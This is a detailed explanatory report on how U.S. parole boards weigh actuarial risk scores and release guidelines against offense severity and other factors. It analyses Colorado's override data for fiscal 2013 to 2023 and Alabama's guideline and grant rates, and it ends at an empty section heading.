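# How parole board members weigh risk scores against offense severity, remorse and victims

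## Parole release decisions and actuarial risk scores

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before the sentence ends and serve the rest of it under supervision in the community. Each U.S. state has its own rules, and boards have the most power in states that use indeterminate sentences. *Levers of Change in Parole Release and Revocation* (Rhine, Mitchell and Reitz, 2019) defines these as sentences whose release date nobody can predict with fair accuracy when the trial ends, because an official will set it later. Under a determinate sentence, the prisoner can more or less work out the date at the start. *The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities* (Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues, 2016) contrasts Minnesota, where state law has the prisoner serve two-thirds of the term in prison and one-third under supervision, with Pennsylvania, where the judge sets a minimum and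 a maximum and the prisoner can ask for parole after serving the minimum.

Discretionary parole is release that a board may grant or refuse. The Council of State Governments Justice Center counts 235 board members who together decide whether more than 210,000 people stay in prison. All of these people have already served any minimum term that the law or the court required.

Wang (2025) surveyed 35 states for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, and found in *Parole in Perspective* that the governor has a part in appointing parole board members in 34 of them, usually with the state senate confirming the choice. In Michigan, the exception, the director of corrections picks the board. Statutes allow for three members in Alabama and 21 in California. Terms run from two to seven years, and most states let members renew them without limit. About half the states list a law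 enforcement background among the qualifications for a seat, and none requires a member who has been in prison. The full board rarely sits together, and panels of two or three are common. Alabama, Georgia and Texas hold no hearing that the prisoner can attend, so members there work from documents and their own deliberations.

### Eligibility and refusal

Statutes usually set when a prisoner first becomes eligible for parole, most often as a percentage of the sentence and sometimes as a fixed number of years. Legislatures have changed these rules over time. According to The Sentencing Project's *Justice Delayed*, a person serving life in Georgia for a serious violent felony becomes eligible after seven years if the crime took place before 1995, after 14 years if it took place between 1995 and 2006, and after 30 years if it took place later.

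Eligibility only opens the question. Under discretionary parole the prisoner has to persuade the board. Under mandatory parole, which some states run alongside it, the law requires release to supervision after a certain time, and the board can typically prevent it only by showing that the person is a danger to the public. (Ten states also have some form of presumptive parole, a rule that eligible people go free unless the board shows a reason to refuse.)

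A prisoner who is refused parole must wait for another hearing, and the length of the wait varies widely by state. Wang lists five states, including Colorado and Wyoming, that must hold a new hearing at least once a year, while Georgia can wait up to eight years and California up to fifteen. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles calls the interval a "set-off" and can make it as long as five years for a list of serious offenses. Some prisoners get no second hearing. In the 2015 survey behind the report by Ruhland and colleagues, 11 of 40 boards said they could refuse parole and order the person to serve out the sentence without further hearings, and another 15 said they could do so with some restrictions.

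### What the law tells boards to decide

Federal law puts little constraint on parole release decisions. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that prisoners have no constitutionally protected interest in parole release unless state law creates one. Legislatures and parole boards therefore write most of the rules.

In 24 of the 35 states that Wang examined, the core standard is a "reasonable probability" that the person will obey the law if released, or something very close to it. Other states put the same idea in older or vaguer words. Michigan's board seeks reasonable assurance that the prisoner will not become "a menace to society," and South Carolina's looks for signs that the person will "lead a correct life," according to the statutes collected in Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary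 parole systems, 2025* (2025).

The legal tests so far call for a forecast of the prisoner's behavior, which a statistical estimate can directly inform. But six states (Alaska, Missouri, Montana, New York, Rhode Island and Tennessee) also tell their boards to consider whether release would diminish the seriousness of the crime or undermine respect for the law. The answer does not depend on what the prisoner will do next. In Tennessee, the board may refuse release on this ground alone only for a list of qualifying crimes. In all 35 states, the board must consider the seriousness of the commitment offense (the crime for which the prisoner is serving the sentence under review), the criminal history, or both. So a board can refuse to release someone it believes is quite safe, and in several states the statute gives it an explicit ground for doing so.

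### How an actuarial risk score works

An actuarial risk score estimates a person's chance of reoffending by applying fixed rules to facts about them. To build a scale, researchers take the records of several thousand people who left prison some years ago and note which of them were rearrested within, say, three years. They look for facts on file that are more common among the rearrested and give each fact points according to how well it separates the two groups. They should then validate the scale by testing it on people whose records weren't used to build it. According to the *Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale* (2025), Colorado's legislature requires the Division of Criminal Justice to revalidate the state's 12-item scale at least every five years.

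Here is an invented scale, much shorter than a real one.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 21 or over: 0; 16 to 20: 2; under 16: 3 |
| Earlier convictions | none: 0; one to three: 1; four or more: 3 |
| Age today | 45 or over: 0; 30 to 44: 1; under 30: 3 |
| Earlier parole revoked | no: 0; yes: 2 |

| Total | Risk band | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Low | 15 of every 100 |
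| 4 to 7 | Medium | 30 of every 100 |
| 8 to 11 | High | 50 of every 100 |

A 52-year-old man who was first arrested at 19 and has two earlier convictions and one failed parole scores 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 points, which puts him in the medium band. At 28, with the same record, he would have scored 8 points and been labeled "high risk."

Both totals describe groups of past prisoners, not him personally. The high band means that 50 of 100 past prisoners with totals like his were rearrested within three years. An older study by the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services examined COMPAS, a widely known commercial tool, and found that police rearrested 16.9 percent of the low-risk group, 32.7 percent of the medium group and 53.8 percent of the high group. Even in the top tenth of scores, the figure was 64.1 percent. The people in that study were on probation, so the rates don't carry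 over to parole, but it is typical for many people in the high group to have no new arrest and for some in the low group to have one. The study also measured the tool's accuracy using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. The tool's AUC was 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A label such as "high risk" depends on what counts as reoffending and where the lines between risk bands are drawn. The State of Oregon estimates the chance of a new felony conviction within three years, using the histories of 345,000 people, and its worked example gives a 39 percent chance. An estimate for any arrest would normally be higher for the same person. Boards worry most about violent crime, which scores can predict less well. For an earlier version of the Colorado scale, the Colorado Division of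 Criminal Justice (2010) reported that the risk of any new arrest rose by 81 percent with each step up its five risk bands, but the risk of a new violent arrest rose by only 30 percent. In Oregon, an association of community corrections directors sets the cut-offs between bands, so whether a given percentage counts as "high" is its decision rather than a statistical finding.

Actuarial risk tools use group rates to make determinations about an individual, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) records as a common objection to them. Interviews seem to have the same problem, because a board member who finds a prisoner convincing is also generalizing from earlier prisoners, but without a written count of how those prisoners did after release. A stronger objection is that a score leaves out whatever its few items do not measure, and the board may know something important that the score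 omits.

### Risk scores and release guidelines

The seriousness of a crime is easy to confuse with the risk of another one. When Colorado's analysts built the 2008 version of their risk scale, they tested whether the type of crime a person had served time for (violent, drug, escape, property or other) helped to predict reoffending. The Colorado Division of Criminal Justice (2009) reported that crime type "was not a predictor," and neither was felony class. The number of felony charges behind the current sentence did help, and the division's *2008 Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale (CARAS)* (2008) assigned 12 points for one charge and 33 for five or more. Analysts in other states may find otherwise. Still, a board member who refuses parole because the crime was terrible is usually not correcting an error in the predicted risk.

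Some boards use a release guideline, a scoring sheet or matrix that combines risk with other factors and suggests release or refusal. The classic form, used in Texas, is a grid with risk along one side and offense severity along the other. The Texas risk instrument covers fixed facts, such as age at first admission to a correctional facility, and things a prisoner can change, such as disciplinary conduct and training completed. The board combines the result with a severity rating for the offense to get a guideline level. The commitment offense is also an item in the risk instrument, so it counts twice. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles (2024) describes the guidelines as an aid that mandates neither a favorable nor an unfavorable decision.

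An override, or departure, is a decision that goes against the risk score or the guideline. It matters which one the board overrides, because a guideline may also count the severity of the offense. Suppose a woman of 60 with a low risk score is serving a sentence for a murder she committed at 25. If the guideline counts severity and suggests refusal, a board that refuses her overrides the score but follows the guideline. If the guideline has already counted the murder and still suggests release, a board that refuses her because of the murder is weighing it a second time. The board may have good reasons, but it is rejecting the state's own formula for balancing severity against other factors.

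### Two directions of override

Overrides come in two kinds, and everything that follows depends on keeping them apart.

| | Board grants parole | Board refuses or defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Guideline suggests release** | Agreement | Denial against the guideline |
| **Guideline suggests refusal** | Release against the guideline | Agreement |

Boards that publish data on how their decisions compare with the guideline often report the agreement rate, the share of all decisions that match the guideline. This rate doesn't distinguish denials where the guideline suggested release from releases where it suggested denial. Two hypothetical boards each make 1,000 decisions, and the guideline suggests release in half of them.

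| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Release suggested, parole granted | 220 | 350 |
| Release suggested, parole refused | 280 | 150 |
| Refusal suggested, parole granted | 20 | 150 |
| Refusal suggested, parole refused | 480 | 350 |
| **Agreement rate** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Denials against the guideline, as a share of suggested releases | 56% | 30% |
| Releases against the guideline, as a share of suggested refusals | 4% | 30% |
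| Grant rate | 24% | 50% |

Board A accepts nearly every refusal its guideline suggests but rejects most of the suggested releases. Board B overrides its guideline equally often in both directions.

The shares in the table matter as well as the counts. For example, if a guideline suggests release for 900 of 1,000 prisoners, a board might refuse 90 of those and release 40 of the other 100. Denials against the guideline would outnumber releases against it by more than two to one. By share, however, the board leans toward release, because it rejected 40 percent of the suggested refusals and only 10 percent of the suggested releases.

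When a board publishes only totals, its overrides can still be separated into denials and releases against the guideline. The share of cases in which the guideline suggested release, minus the actual grant rate, equals denials against the guideline minus releases against it, as a share of all decisions. For Board A, that difference is 50 − 24 = 26 points. Subtracting the agreement rate from 100% gives the sum of the two kinds of override, 30 points. A sum of 30 and a difference of 26 mean 28 points of denials and 2 of releases, which matches the table. The calculation requires both the sum and the difference.

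### The national picture

Parole grant rates vary widely across the United States. In the latest year for which Wang had data, 2023 or 2024, Wyoming's board granted parole in 76 percent of hearings and South Carolina's in 4 percent. California, with more than 6,000 hearings, granted about one in five. Only ten states granted parole in at least half of hearings. Rates were lower than in 2019 in 21 states and higher in seven. These rates are only roughly comparable, because boards see different mixes of prisoners and the Prison Policy Initiative counts "continued" cases as denials, while some states do not. A low grant rate also doesn't prove that a board is overriding its guideline, since a strict guideline could produce a low rate by itself.

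Hearings have also become rarer. In the 25 states with usable totals, boards held 270,081 hearings in 2019 or 2020 and 201,358 in 2023 or 2024, a fall of about a quarter. Most of the drop seems to have come early. CSG Justice Center's *Key Findings*, which covers a somewhat different set of states, reports that hearings fell 27 percent between 2019 and 2022 and the number of people released on parole fell 41 percent. Shrinking prison populations do not explain the decline. Georgia's prison population grew by over 7 percent between 2021 and 2023, yet its board held 22 percent fewer hearings in 2024 than in 2019 and granted parole to 42 percent fewer people.

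Nearly all parole boards now use an actuarial risk tool. In the 2015 survey by Ruhland and colleagues, 36 of 40 boards used one, up from 48 percent of boards in 1991 and 73 percent in 2008. Wang likewise found that most of 35 boards consult one at some point. Only 17 of 39 boards had guidelines in 2015. Members of the other 22 had no rule for how a score should affect their decisions, so a researcher would have to choose a cut-off before counting overrides there.

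The same survey asked the chairs of 29 boards to rank 17 factors by importance. The nature of the present offense ranked first, with an average rank of 3.4, and its severity ranked second, at 3.7. The risk score came fifth, at 6.0, behind the prior criminal record and the prison disciplinary record. These rankings are the chairs' general impressions, not weights measured in actual cases. They are also in slight tension with another answer, in which 31 of 35 boards said they considered low-risk prisoners for release at the earliest possible time.

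Wang argues that members who depart from guidelines tend to do so to keep people in prison, and points to Alabama and West Virginia, where the guidelines suggested a far higher grant rate than the actual one in every month charted for 2023 or 2024. By the subtraction above, denials against the guideline must have outnumbered releases against it in both states. The gap alone doesn't show how many there were of each, but Colorado's board reports both numbers for its own decisions.

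## Colorado: departures from a release guideline, counted in both directions

Colorado's parole board has nine members. When they consider a prisoner for discretionary parole, their software displays the result of the Parole Board Release Guideline Instrument. State law lets a member reject the result but requires them to enter a reason. It also requires an annual report to the legislature on the outcomes. Ford's (2025) *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions* covers fiscal year 2023 (July 2022 to June 2023) and separately counts denials and releases that departed from the guideline.

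### How the instrument works

The guideline has thirteen items. Eight of them produce a risk level and five produce a readiness level.

The risk calculation starts from the state's actuarial risk scale, which sorts prisoners into five bands from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). In the version then in use, 14.7 percent of people in the lowest band and 77.8 percent in the highest had a technical violation, an arrest or a felony filing within five years of release. The other seven items move the starting number up or down:

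- A serious disciplinary offense in the past 12 months, or any finding in prison of harassing the victim, puts the person at the highest level.
- A lesser disciplinary offense in the past three months adds two levels, and so does an escape or attempted escape.
- A clean recent disciplinary record takes off a fraction of a level.
- Being 60 or older takes off two levels, and so does a debilitating illness.
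- If the board member thinks the person would be manageable in the community, that takes off one level.

A total below 2 counts as very low risk and a total of 5 or more as very high. A 62-year-old man whose actuarial band is "high" starts at 4. His age brings him to 2 and a clean disciplinary record takes him just under 2, so the guideline puts him at very low risk. Age is already a factor in the actuarial scale, so it counts twice. The guideline's risk levels are therefore not actuarial findings, and the reoffending rates above do not apply to them.

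Readiness is the average of five items. Two come from a standard assessment of needs such as housing, work and drug use, and the other three are the board member's ratings of the prisoner's programs, treatment and parole plan. An average of 3 or more is high readiness, 2 to 3 is medium, and below 2 is low.

The member who decides the case supplies four of the thirteen items, including the rating of whether the person would be manageable in the community. A member who leans toward refusal may rate the parole plan as weak, which may turn a suggested release into a suggested deferral. The override counts could then understate how often members disagree with the guideline, though nobody has shown that this happens.

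The guideline is a grid of 15 cells that combines five risk levels with three readiness levels. Each cell contains a recommendation to release or to defer, which means refusing parole for now. The recommendation is release for everyone at very low risk and deferral for everyone at very high risk. People at low or medium risk need at least medium readiness to be recommended for release, and people at high risk need high readiness. A state commission on criminal justice chose this pattern as a matter of policy rather than deriving it from data on how released prisoners behaved.

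Unlike the Texas grid, Colorado's has no scale for offense severity. The actuarial scale counts a person's most serious crime, but only as a predictor of reoffending. A Colorado board member who refuses parole because the crime was terrible is therefore adding a factor the guideline omits, rather than counting severity twice.

### Fiscal year 2023

One board member conducts most first hearings, and a second member reviews the decision. In fiscal 2023, the guideline produced a recommendation in 3,553 of these cases.

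| | Parole granted | Parole deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guideline suggested release** | 1,033 (52.5%) | 934 (47.5%) | 1,967 |
| **Guideline suggested deferral** | 151 (9.5%) | 1,435 (90.5%) | 1,586 |

Members rejected nearly half of the suggested releases and fewer than one in ten of the suggested deferrals. Denials against the guideline outnumbered releases against it by six to one. The guideline suggested release for 55.4 percent of prisoners, and members granted it to 33.3 percent. The agreement rate was 69.5 percent. (Ford calls a denial against the guideline a "release departure" and a release against it a "deferral departure," which is easy to read the wrong way round.)

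The next table gives the guideline's advice in each cell and the share of prisoners there to whom members granted parole.

| Risk level | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Release: 81.5% | Release: 52.2% | Release: 26.0% |
| Low | Release: 76.1% | Release: 38.5% | Defer: 4.0% |
| Medium | Release: 64.6% | Release: 32.9% | Defer: 6.1% |
| High | Release: 73.4% | Defer: 17.5% | Defer: 4.1% |
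| Very high | Defer: 38.3% | Defer: 14.7% | Defer: 2.4% |

Grant rates fall steeply as readiness declines and much less as risk rises. High-risk prisoners with high readiness were granted parole far more often than very-low-risk prisoners with low readiness. This seems inconsistent with the Colorado State Board of Parole's *Annual Report* (2025), which describes the risk of reoffending as the board's "central focus."

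The cell for very low risk and low readiness accounts for 325 of the 934 denials against the guideline. Members seem to reject the rule that very low risk is enough by itself for release. If the state changed that cell's recommendation to deferral, the agreement rate for the same decisions would rise to 75.4 percent. Denials would then make up 39.9 percent of suggested releases, and releases 13.1 percent of suggested deferrals, so most of the imbalance would remain. The imbalance also appears at the far corners of the grid, where the guideline's advice is least debatable. Of the 1,183 prisoners with low or very low risk and medium or high readiness, members deferred 446, or 38 percent. Of the 1,025 with high or very high risk and low or medium readiness, they released 85, or 8 percent.

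Some of the denials made little difference to how long the person stayed in prison. Colorado sets a mandatory release date for most prisoners, and in 378 of the 934 cases that date was due before the next hearing, so the members let the prisoner wait for it. The board has told Ford that an imminent date makes an earlier release hard to process, but that can explain only a small part of the 934 denials. Members deferred 204 people who were within three months of their mandatory date. Even if the guideline had suggested release for all of them, 730 denials against it would remain.

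### The reasons members gave

Members can enter several reasons for one override, and usually do. Ford sorted the reasons into seven categories for each direction of override and counted the cases in which a member mentioned each category at least once.

| Reasons for 934 denials against the guideline | Share of cases | Reasons for 151 releases against the guideline | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
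| Risk concerns | 83.6% | Good parole plan | 69.5% |
| Treatment or other needs | 52.1% | Treatment progress | 47.7% |
| Weak parole plan | 30.0% | Reduced or mitigated risk | 47.0% |
| Attitude or presentation | 28.6% | Growth, positive attitude | 41.7% |
| Time served, file review or imminent release date | 23.8% | Performance in the community | 41.1% |
| Need to settle in a community placement | 16.1% | Program participation | 36.4% |
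| Program participation | 13.4% | Enough time served or imminent release date | 6.0% |

The top reason for denial was "risk concerns," although the guideline had put 82.5 percent of these same prisoners at low or very low risk. The category covers high risk scores, misconduct in prison, failures on an earlier parole or in a community placement, worries about drug use, and the crime of conviction itself. It therefore mixes the chance of another crime with the seriousness of the original offense. Ford's summary mentions the severity of the crime first among the concerns but doesn't count it separately, so the Colorado figures can't show how often the commitment offense was the real obstacle.

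The time category is also mixed, covering both members who thought the crime deserved more time in prison and members who saw that the person would be out soon anyway. "Attitude or presentation" is clearer. It means the prisoner failed to take responsibility, played down the crime, or said something that the file contradicted.

Several of the other reasons repeat items the guideline already counted. For example, a member's rating of the parole plan goes into the readiness level, and the guideline may still suggest release. If the member then cites the weak plan as the reason for refusing, he or she gives the plan more weight than the formula does. The reasons for release work similarly, since most concern readiness and fewer than half of the cases mention lower risk.

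Members typed all of these justifications into a form, entering 3,567 for the 934 denials, or almost four per case. The entries are decent evidence of which reasons members consider respectable, but weaker evidence of which consideration decided a case.

When the board grants parole against the guideline, it can also hold the person until a treatment program ends or housing is in place, and it can reverse the decision if the condition is not met. Ford counts these cases as releases if the condition was still pending at the end of the year.

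### Eleven years of overrides

The state introduced the guideline in September 2012. The table covers single-member hearings for each fiscal year since then, and the two override columns are 100 minus Ford's agreement figures.

| Fiscal year | Guideline suggested release | Parole granted | Denials against the guideline, share of suggested releases | Releases against the guideline, share of suggested deferrals | Agreement rate |
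|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.6% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 17.6% | 69.3% |
| 2014 | 49.8% | 32.3% | 45.1% | 9.9% | 72.6% |
| 2015 | 51.5% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 8.7% | 72.6% |
| 2016 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 10.7% | 72.2% |
| 2017 | 48.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 73.6% |
| 2018 | 50.4% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| 2019 | 52.2% | 49.6% | 28.0% | 25.2% | 73.3% |
| 2020 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 21.6% | 31.9% | 73.5% |
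| 2021 | 57.1% | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% | 70.3% |
| 2022 | 54.2% | 39.3% | 40.8% | 15.8% | 70.6% |
| 2023 | 55.4% | 33.3% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 69.5% |

Ford recalculated these figures by applying the fiscal 2023 rules for selecting cases to every earlier year, so a number here may not match that year's original report. For fiscal 2020, the original report has 5,007 hearings and a grant rate of 56.4 percent, and the recalculated series has 5,001 hearings and a grant rate of 56.5 percent.

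The agreement rate stayed within about four points for eleven years, averaging 71.9 percent, while the grant rate rose from 32 percent to 56 and fell back to 33. The guideline's advice hardly changed, but the members changed how often they rejected its recommendations to release and its recommendations to deny. In fiscal 2014, denials against the guideline made up about 22 percent of all decisions and releases against it about 5 percent. In fiscal 2020, the shares were about 11 and 15 percent. Total departures were nearly the same in both years, so a legislator who read only the agreement rate would have missed the biggest change in the board's behavior since the guideline began.

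For fiscal 2020, Ford (2023), in *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions*, counted 747 releases and 574 denials that went against the guideline. Members released 31.7 percent of the people the guideline suggested deferring and deferred 21.7 percent of those it suggested releasing. The reasons also shifted a little, with mitigated risk ranking above a good parole plan among the reasons for release. In fiscal 2021, members still rejected a larger share of suggested deferrals than of suggested releases. But the guideline suggested release more often that year, and denials against it slightly outnumbered releases against it, roughly 500 to 450.

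So the lopsided overrides of fiscal 2023 are not a fixed trait of this board.

### The pandemic and the reversal

COVID-19 only partly explains the 2020 figures. The grant rate had already risen from 35.4 percent in fiscal 2017 to 49.6 percent in fiscal 2019, which ended nine months before the pandemic reached Colorado's prisons. Ford attributes the earlier rise to an effort to find more candidates for release as the state tried to manage its prison population. A May 2019 law also made some denials harder by requiring a majority vote of the full board to defer a low-risk prisoner who has an approved parole plan and whom the guideline suggests releasing.

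*Balancing Risk* (Gaes and Laskorunsky, 2023), a study from the Robina Institute, a criminal law center at the University of Minnesota, examines how the pandemic affected parole in Colorado, using decisions from January 2018 to December 2020. In March and April 2020, Governor Jared Polis issued orders that extended early release for serious medical conditions to prisoners at high risk of dying from the virus and let the head of the prison system award extra time off some sentences. Board members told the researchers that they were trying to parole more people and had recalibrated how they judged risk. The board granted parole in about 56 percent of the cases it heard in March 2020, and the number of people leaving on discretionary parole rose from between 300 and 400 a month to 685 in April.

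Gaes and Laskorunsky checked whether the grant rate was higher because safer prisoners were coming up for parole, but the average risk and readiness scores of the people before the board barely changed. They then used logistic regression to model the release decision from the two scores, with 17,779 decisions from before March 2020 and 6,767 from after. A risk score one standard deviation higher lowered the chance of release by 5.9 percentage points before the pandemic and 4.0 points afterward. A readiness score one standard deviation lower reduced it by 16.2 points before and 16.0 after.

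Members thus became slightly more relaxed about risk but not about readiness, and they granted more parole at every level of both. The study puts the average chance of release at 43 percent before and 57 percent after. The second figure should probably be 53, because the chances of release and deferral in the study's table add up to 100 percent only if two of the entries are swapped. The model leaves out the offense and the time served, and it excludes about a quarter of decisions because their risk scores were missing.

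The reversal was not a clear success for early release. The board made heavy use of "fast-track" reviews, which skip the hearing for low-risk, high-readiness prisoners, but these prisoners left only 13 days earlier than comparable prisoners, a difference that could be due to chance. Those released on medical grounds, who often had long sentences for serious crimes, left about seven months earlier.

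On May 9, 2020, police arrested a man on suspicion of murder who had been released on medical grounds. Public criticism followed, and on May 22 Governor Polis let the expanded powers under his orders lapse.

The sources differ on when the board's own change of practice ended. Gaes and Laskorunsky write that the grant rate had returned to its pre-pandemic level by July 2020. In Ford's series, members granted parole in 55.6 percent of single-member hearings in fiscal 2021, which began that month. The two can be partly reconciled, because the pre-pandemic level was already high by Colorado standards and Gaes and Laskorunsky's study covers a wider set of cases, including full-board decisions and people convicted of sex offenses. Still, in the state's figures the large drop came in fiscal 2022, when the rate fell 16 points, and the decline continued in fiscal 2023.

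Ford suggests that the prison population may have changed after the pandemic and that temporary release practices had wound down. There is little support for the first suggestion in the guideline's recommendations. The guideline recommended release for 57.1 percent of prisoners in fiscal 2021 and 55.4 percent in fiscal 2023, a small decline compared with the 22-point fall in the grant rate. Turnover on the board may also have mattered, since neither of the two members Gaes and Laskorunsky consulted about pandemic practice decided any of the fiscal 2023 cases. But this is a guess, because Ford does not break the decisions down by member.

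### Single members and the full board

At a first hearing, the member can grant parole, grant it subject to a condition, defer, or refer the case to the full board. The full board does not interview the prisoner, and normally at least four members must agree. Outcomes for the two groups look very different in fiscal 2023, and the last column combines them.

| | Single members | Full board | Both |
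|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with guideline advice | 3,553 | 1,368 | 4,921 |
| Guideline suggested release | 55.4% | 85.0% | 63.6% |
| Parole granted | 33.3% | 67.8% | 42.9% |
| Denials against the guideline, share of suggested releases | 47.5% | 27.9% | 40.2% |
| Releases against the guideline, share of suggested deferrals | 9.5% | 43.4% | 13.4% |
| Agreement rate | 69.5% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

The full board and single members decide on different groups of prisoners, so the full board's higher grant rate can't show that members are bolder when they share the blame for a bad release. Suppose a member hears 30 people whose crimes mean that only the full board can release them. The member defers 20 and sends the 10 who might be ready to the full board. Single members' totals then gain 20 deferrals and no grants, while the full board gets 10 promising cases. Its grant rate would be higher even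 if every member always applied the same standard.

Ford says that in sex offense cases, members refer to the full board only those prisoners they might release and defer the rest themselves. The rules also call for full-board review of violent crimes. If members screen those cases in the same way, the single-member figures leave out nearly every favorable decision about a violent crime. The scores are consistent with this screening, since 92 percent of the prisoners who reached the full board had medium or high readiness, compared with 58 percent at single-member hearings. Other cases reach the full board because the first member wants to refuse release. The law requires a full-board majority to defer certain low-risk prisoners and people who have completed a community corrections program, so a single member can't defer them alone.

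Referral also affects the 47.5 percent override rate, which covers only single-member hearings. Members had already sent many of the strongest candidates to the full board. When the full board's decisions are included, 1,259 of 3,130 suggested releases were denied, or 40.2 percent. This is a better estimate of how often Colorado prisoners with a favorable recommendation fail to get parole. Denials against the guideline still outnumber releases against it by about five to one.

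Full-board decisions are less informative about why members depart from the guideline. In 49 of the 89 releases against the guideline, the recorded reasons included the phrase "full Board decision," and in 22 of those it was the only reason. The law requires a reason, which is hard for a group to give when its members may agree on the result but not on the grounds.

### What the guideline leaves out

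The guideline includes no recommendation for people labeled as sex offenders, who accounted for 1,047 of the 6,066 discretionary decisions in fiscal 2023. State law requires the board to apply separate criteria to them, centered on specialized treatment. The board released 22.4 percent of them. In 2016 the prison system narrowed the label to people with a court finding of a sex offense. The board continued to treat some others the same way because of sexual misconduct in prison or an earlier sex offense, and they accounted for 80 of the 1,047 decisions.

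Members can also skip the guideline with a bypass button, which has been in the software since 2017. The button turns off the recommendation, so a bypassed case can't appear in the data as an override. This now has little effect on the data, because in fiscal 2023 members used the button in only 97 of the 3,650 single-member cases where the guideline would have applied. They deferred 83 of those 97 people.

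For everyone else, the formula omits factors that members say they consider. Besides the severity of the crime, Ford lists the person's record on probation or in community corrections, the amount of treatment received, combinations of several serious needs, and how recent, frequent and serious any misconduct in prison was. In fiscal 2017 the board proposed a revision to cover such factors, but the project has been suspended since May 2021. Ford stresses that the guideline is advice and not a standard for grading members, which is fair, since a member may know about repeated failed placements that the formula leaves out. But the formula had the same gaps in fiscal 2020, when most overrides went toward release, so missing information can explain why members depart from the guideline but not why the main direction of those departures changes from year to year.

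Official counts of overrides come out years after the period they cover. Ford's *Analysis* (2023) for fiscal 2021 was published in October 2023, and Ford's *Analysis* (2025) for fiscal 2022 in September 2025. The fiscal 2023 report, published two months later, has the newest count. The Colorado State Board of Parole has since published its own figures for fiscal 2025, when it held 10,944 application hearings and still used the guideline, but they include no agreement rate or overrides. There are signs of change since 2023. The Center Square's *Colorado releasing more prisoners on discretionary parole* describes a presentation by legislative staff that showed discretionary releases rising, with data through fiscal 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act*, from 2025, would presume parole for certain low- and very low-risk prisoners. The rise in releases could mean that the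 board denied parole against the guideline less often, or only that more prisoners were eligible.

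## Alabama: a guideline the board ignored and then rewrote

Colorado's guideline stayed much the same while its board members followed it more at some times and less at others. Alabama's three-member Board of Pardons and Paroles refused parole to most of the people its guideline favored, year after year, then adopted a stricter guideline in 2025. The official rate of agreement between the board's decisions and the guideline then rose from 29 percent to 87 percent, although the share of applicants granted parole fell slightly.

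### The 2020 score sheet

Alabama law requires a parole guideline but lets the board reject it. The Code of Alabama's *Standards for Release of Prisoners on Parole* (2023) lists six things the guideline must cover, including the risk of reoffending, the severity of the crime, and the views of victims, prosecutors and police. The guideline must be "actuarially based," and the board must review it every three years.

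The Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines* (2020) turned that list into six scores, which are added up. A higher total is worse.

| Category | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of the offense | low 0, moderate 1, high 2 |
| Actuarial risk | low 0, moderate 2, high 3, very high 5 |
| Misconduct in the past 12 months | none 0, non-violent 1, one violent incident 2, two or more 5 |
| Required programs | completed, or reasonable effort made 0; no reasonable effort 2; refused or expelled 3 |
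| Release plan | complete 0, in development 1, none 2 |
| Views of victims, officials and community | support 0, neutral or none 1, opposition 2 |

The guideline suggests release for a total of 0 to 7 and refusal for 8 or more. The risk level comes from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a general-purpose tool. People with sex offenses also get a score on the Static-99, a tool made for that group, and the higher of the two risk levels counts.

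The worst possible total is 19, so a cut-off of 8 is fairly generous. A high-risk prisoner (3 points) with a high-severity crime (2) and opposition to their release (2) totals 7 if no other factor adds points, which still suggests release.

### Eight years of grants

The board's decisions went the other way. A man on parole killed three people in Guntersville in 2018, and the legislature overhauled the board the next year. The figures come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). (The bureau supervises people on parole and publishes the statistics, while the board decides.)

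| Fiscal year (October to September) | Decisions | Paroles granted | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,993 | 3,730 | 53% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 1,368 | 31% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 548 | 20% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 648 | 15% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 409 | 10% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 312 | 8% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 565 | 20% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 589 | 23% |

In 2023 the guideline suggested release for about 80 percent of applicants, according to Hrynkiw's al.com report *Ala. parole board accepts new guidelines, will allow inmates to submit videos*. In 2024 the figure was between 75 and 90 percent. For fiscal 2025 it was 79 percent, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) for September.

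The same September report gives a "conformance rate" of 29 percent for fiscal 2025 and defines it as the share of cases in which the board's decision matched the guideline's recommendation. The numbers don't fit that definition. In September 2025 the guideline suggested release for 144 people and the board paroled 53. Dividing 53 by 144 gives 37 percent, the published rate for that month. The same division reproduces the rate for all twelve months, and for men, women and nearly every other group in the September table. So the bureau seems to have divided all grants by all suggested grants. That ratio doesn't show whether the people paroled were those the guideline suggested releasing, and it leaves out cases in which the board and the guideline agreed on denial.

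The true agreement rate must have been different. If the guideline suggested release for 79 percent of applicants and the board released 23 percent, the board denied at least 56 percent of all applicants against the guideline's suggestion, so the two agreed in at most 44 percent of cases. The board also rejected at least 71 percent of the suggested releases, compared with 40 percent in Colorado in fiscal 2023.

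*Amid legislative pressure, Alabama parole board proposes new release guidelines* (Alabama Daily News, 2025) reports 12 percent conformance for fiscal 2023. This is probably a similar ratio rather than the share of decisions that matched the guideline. The guideline suggested release for 80 percent and the board granted it to 8 percent, so the share of matching decisions could be as low as 12 percent only if the guideline had suggested refusing everyone the board paroled.

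### Grants by risk level

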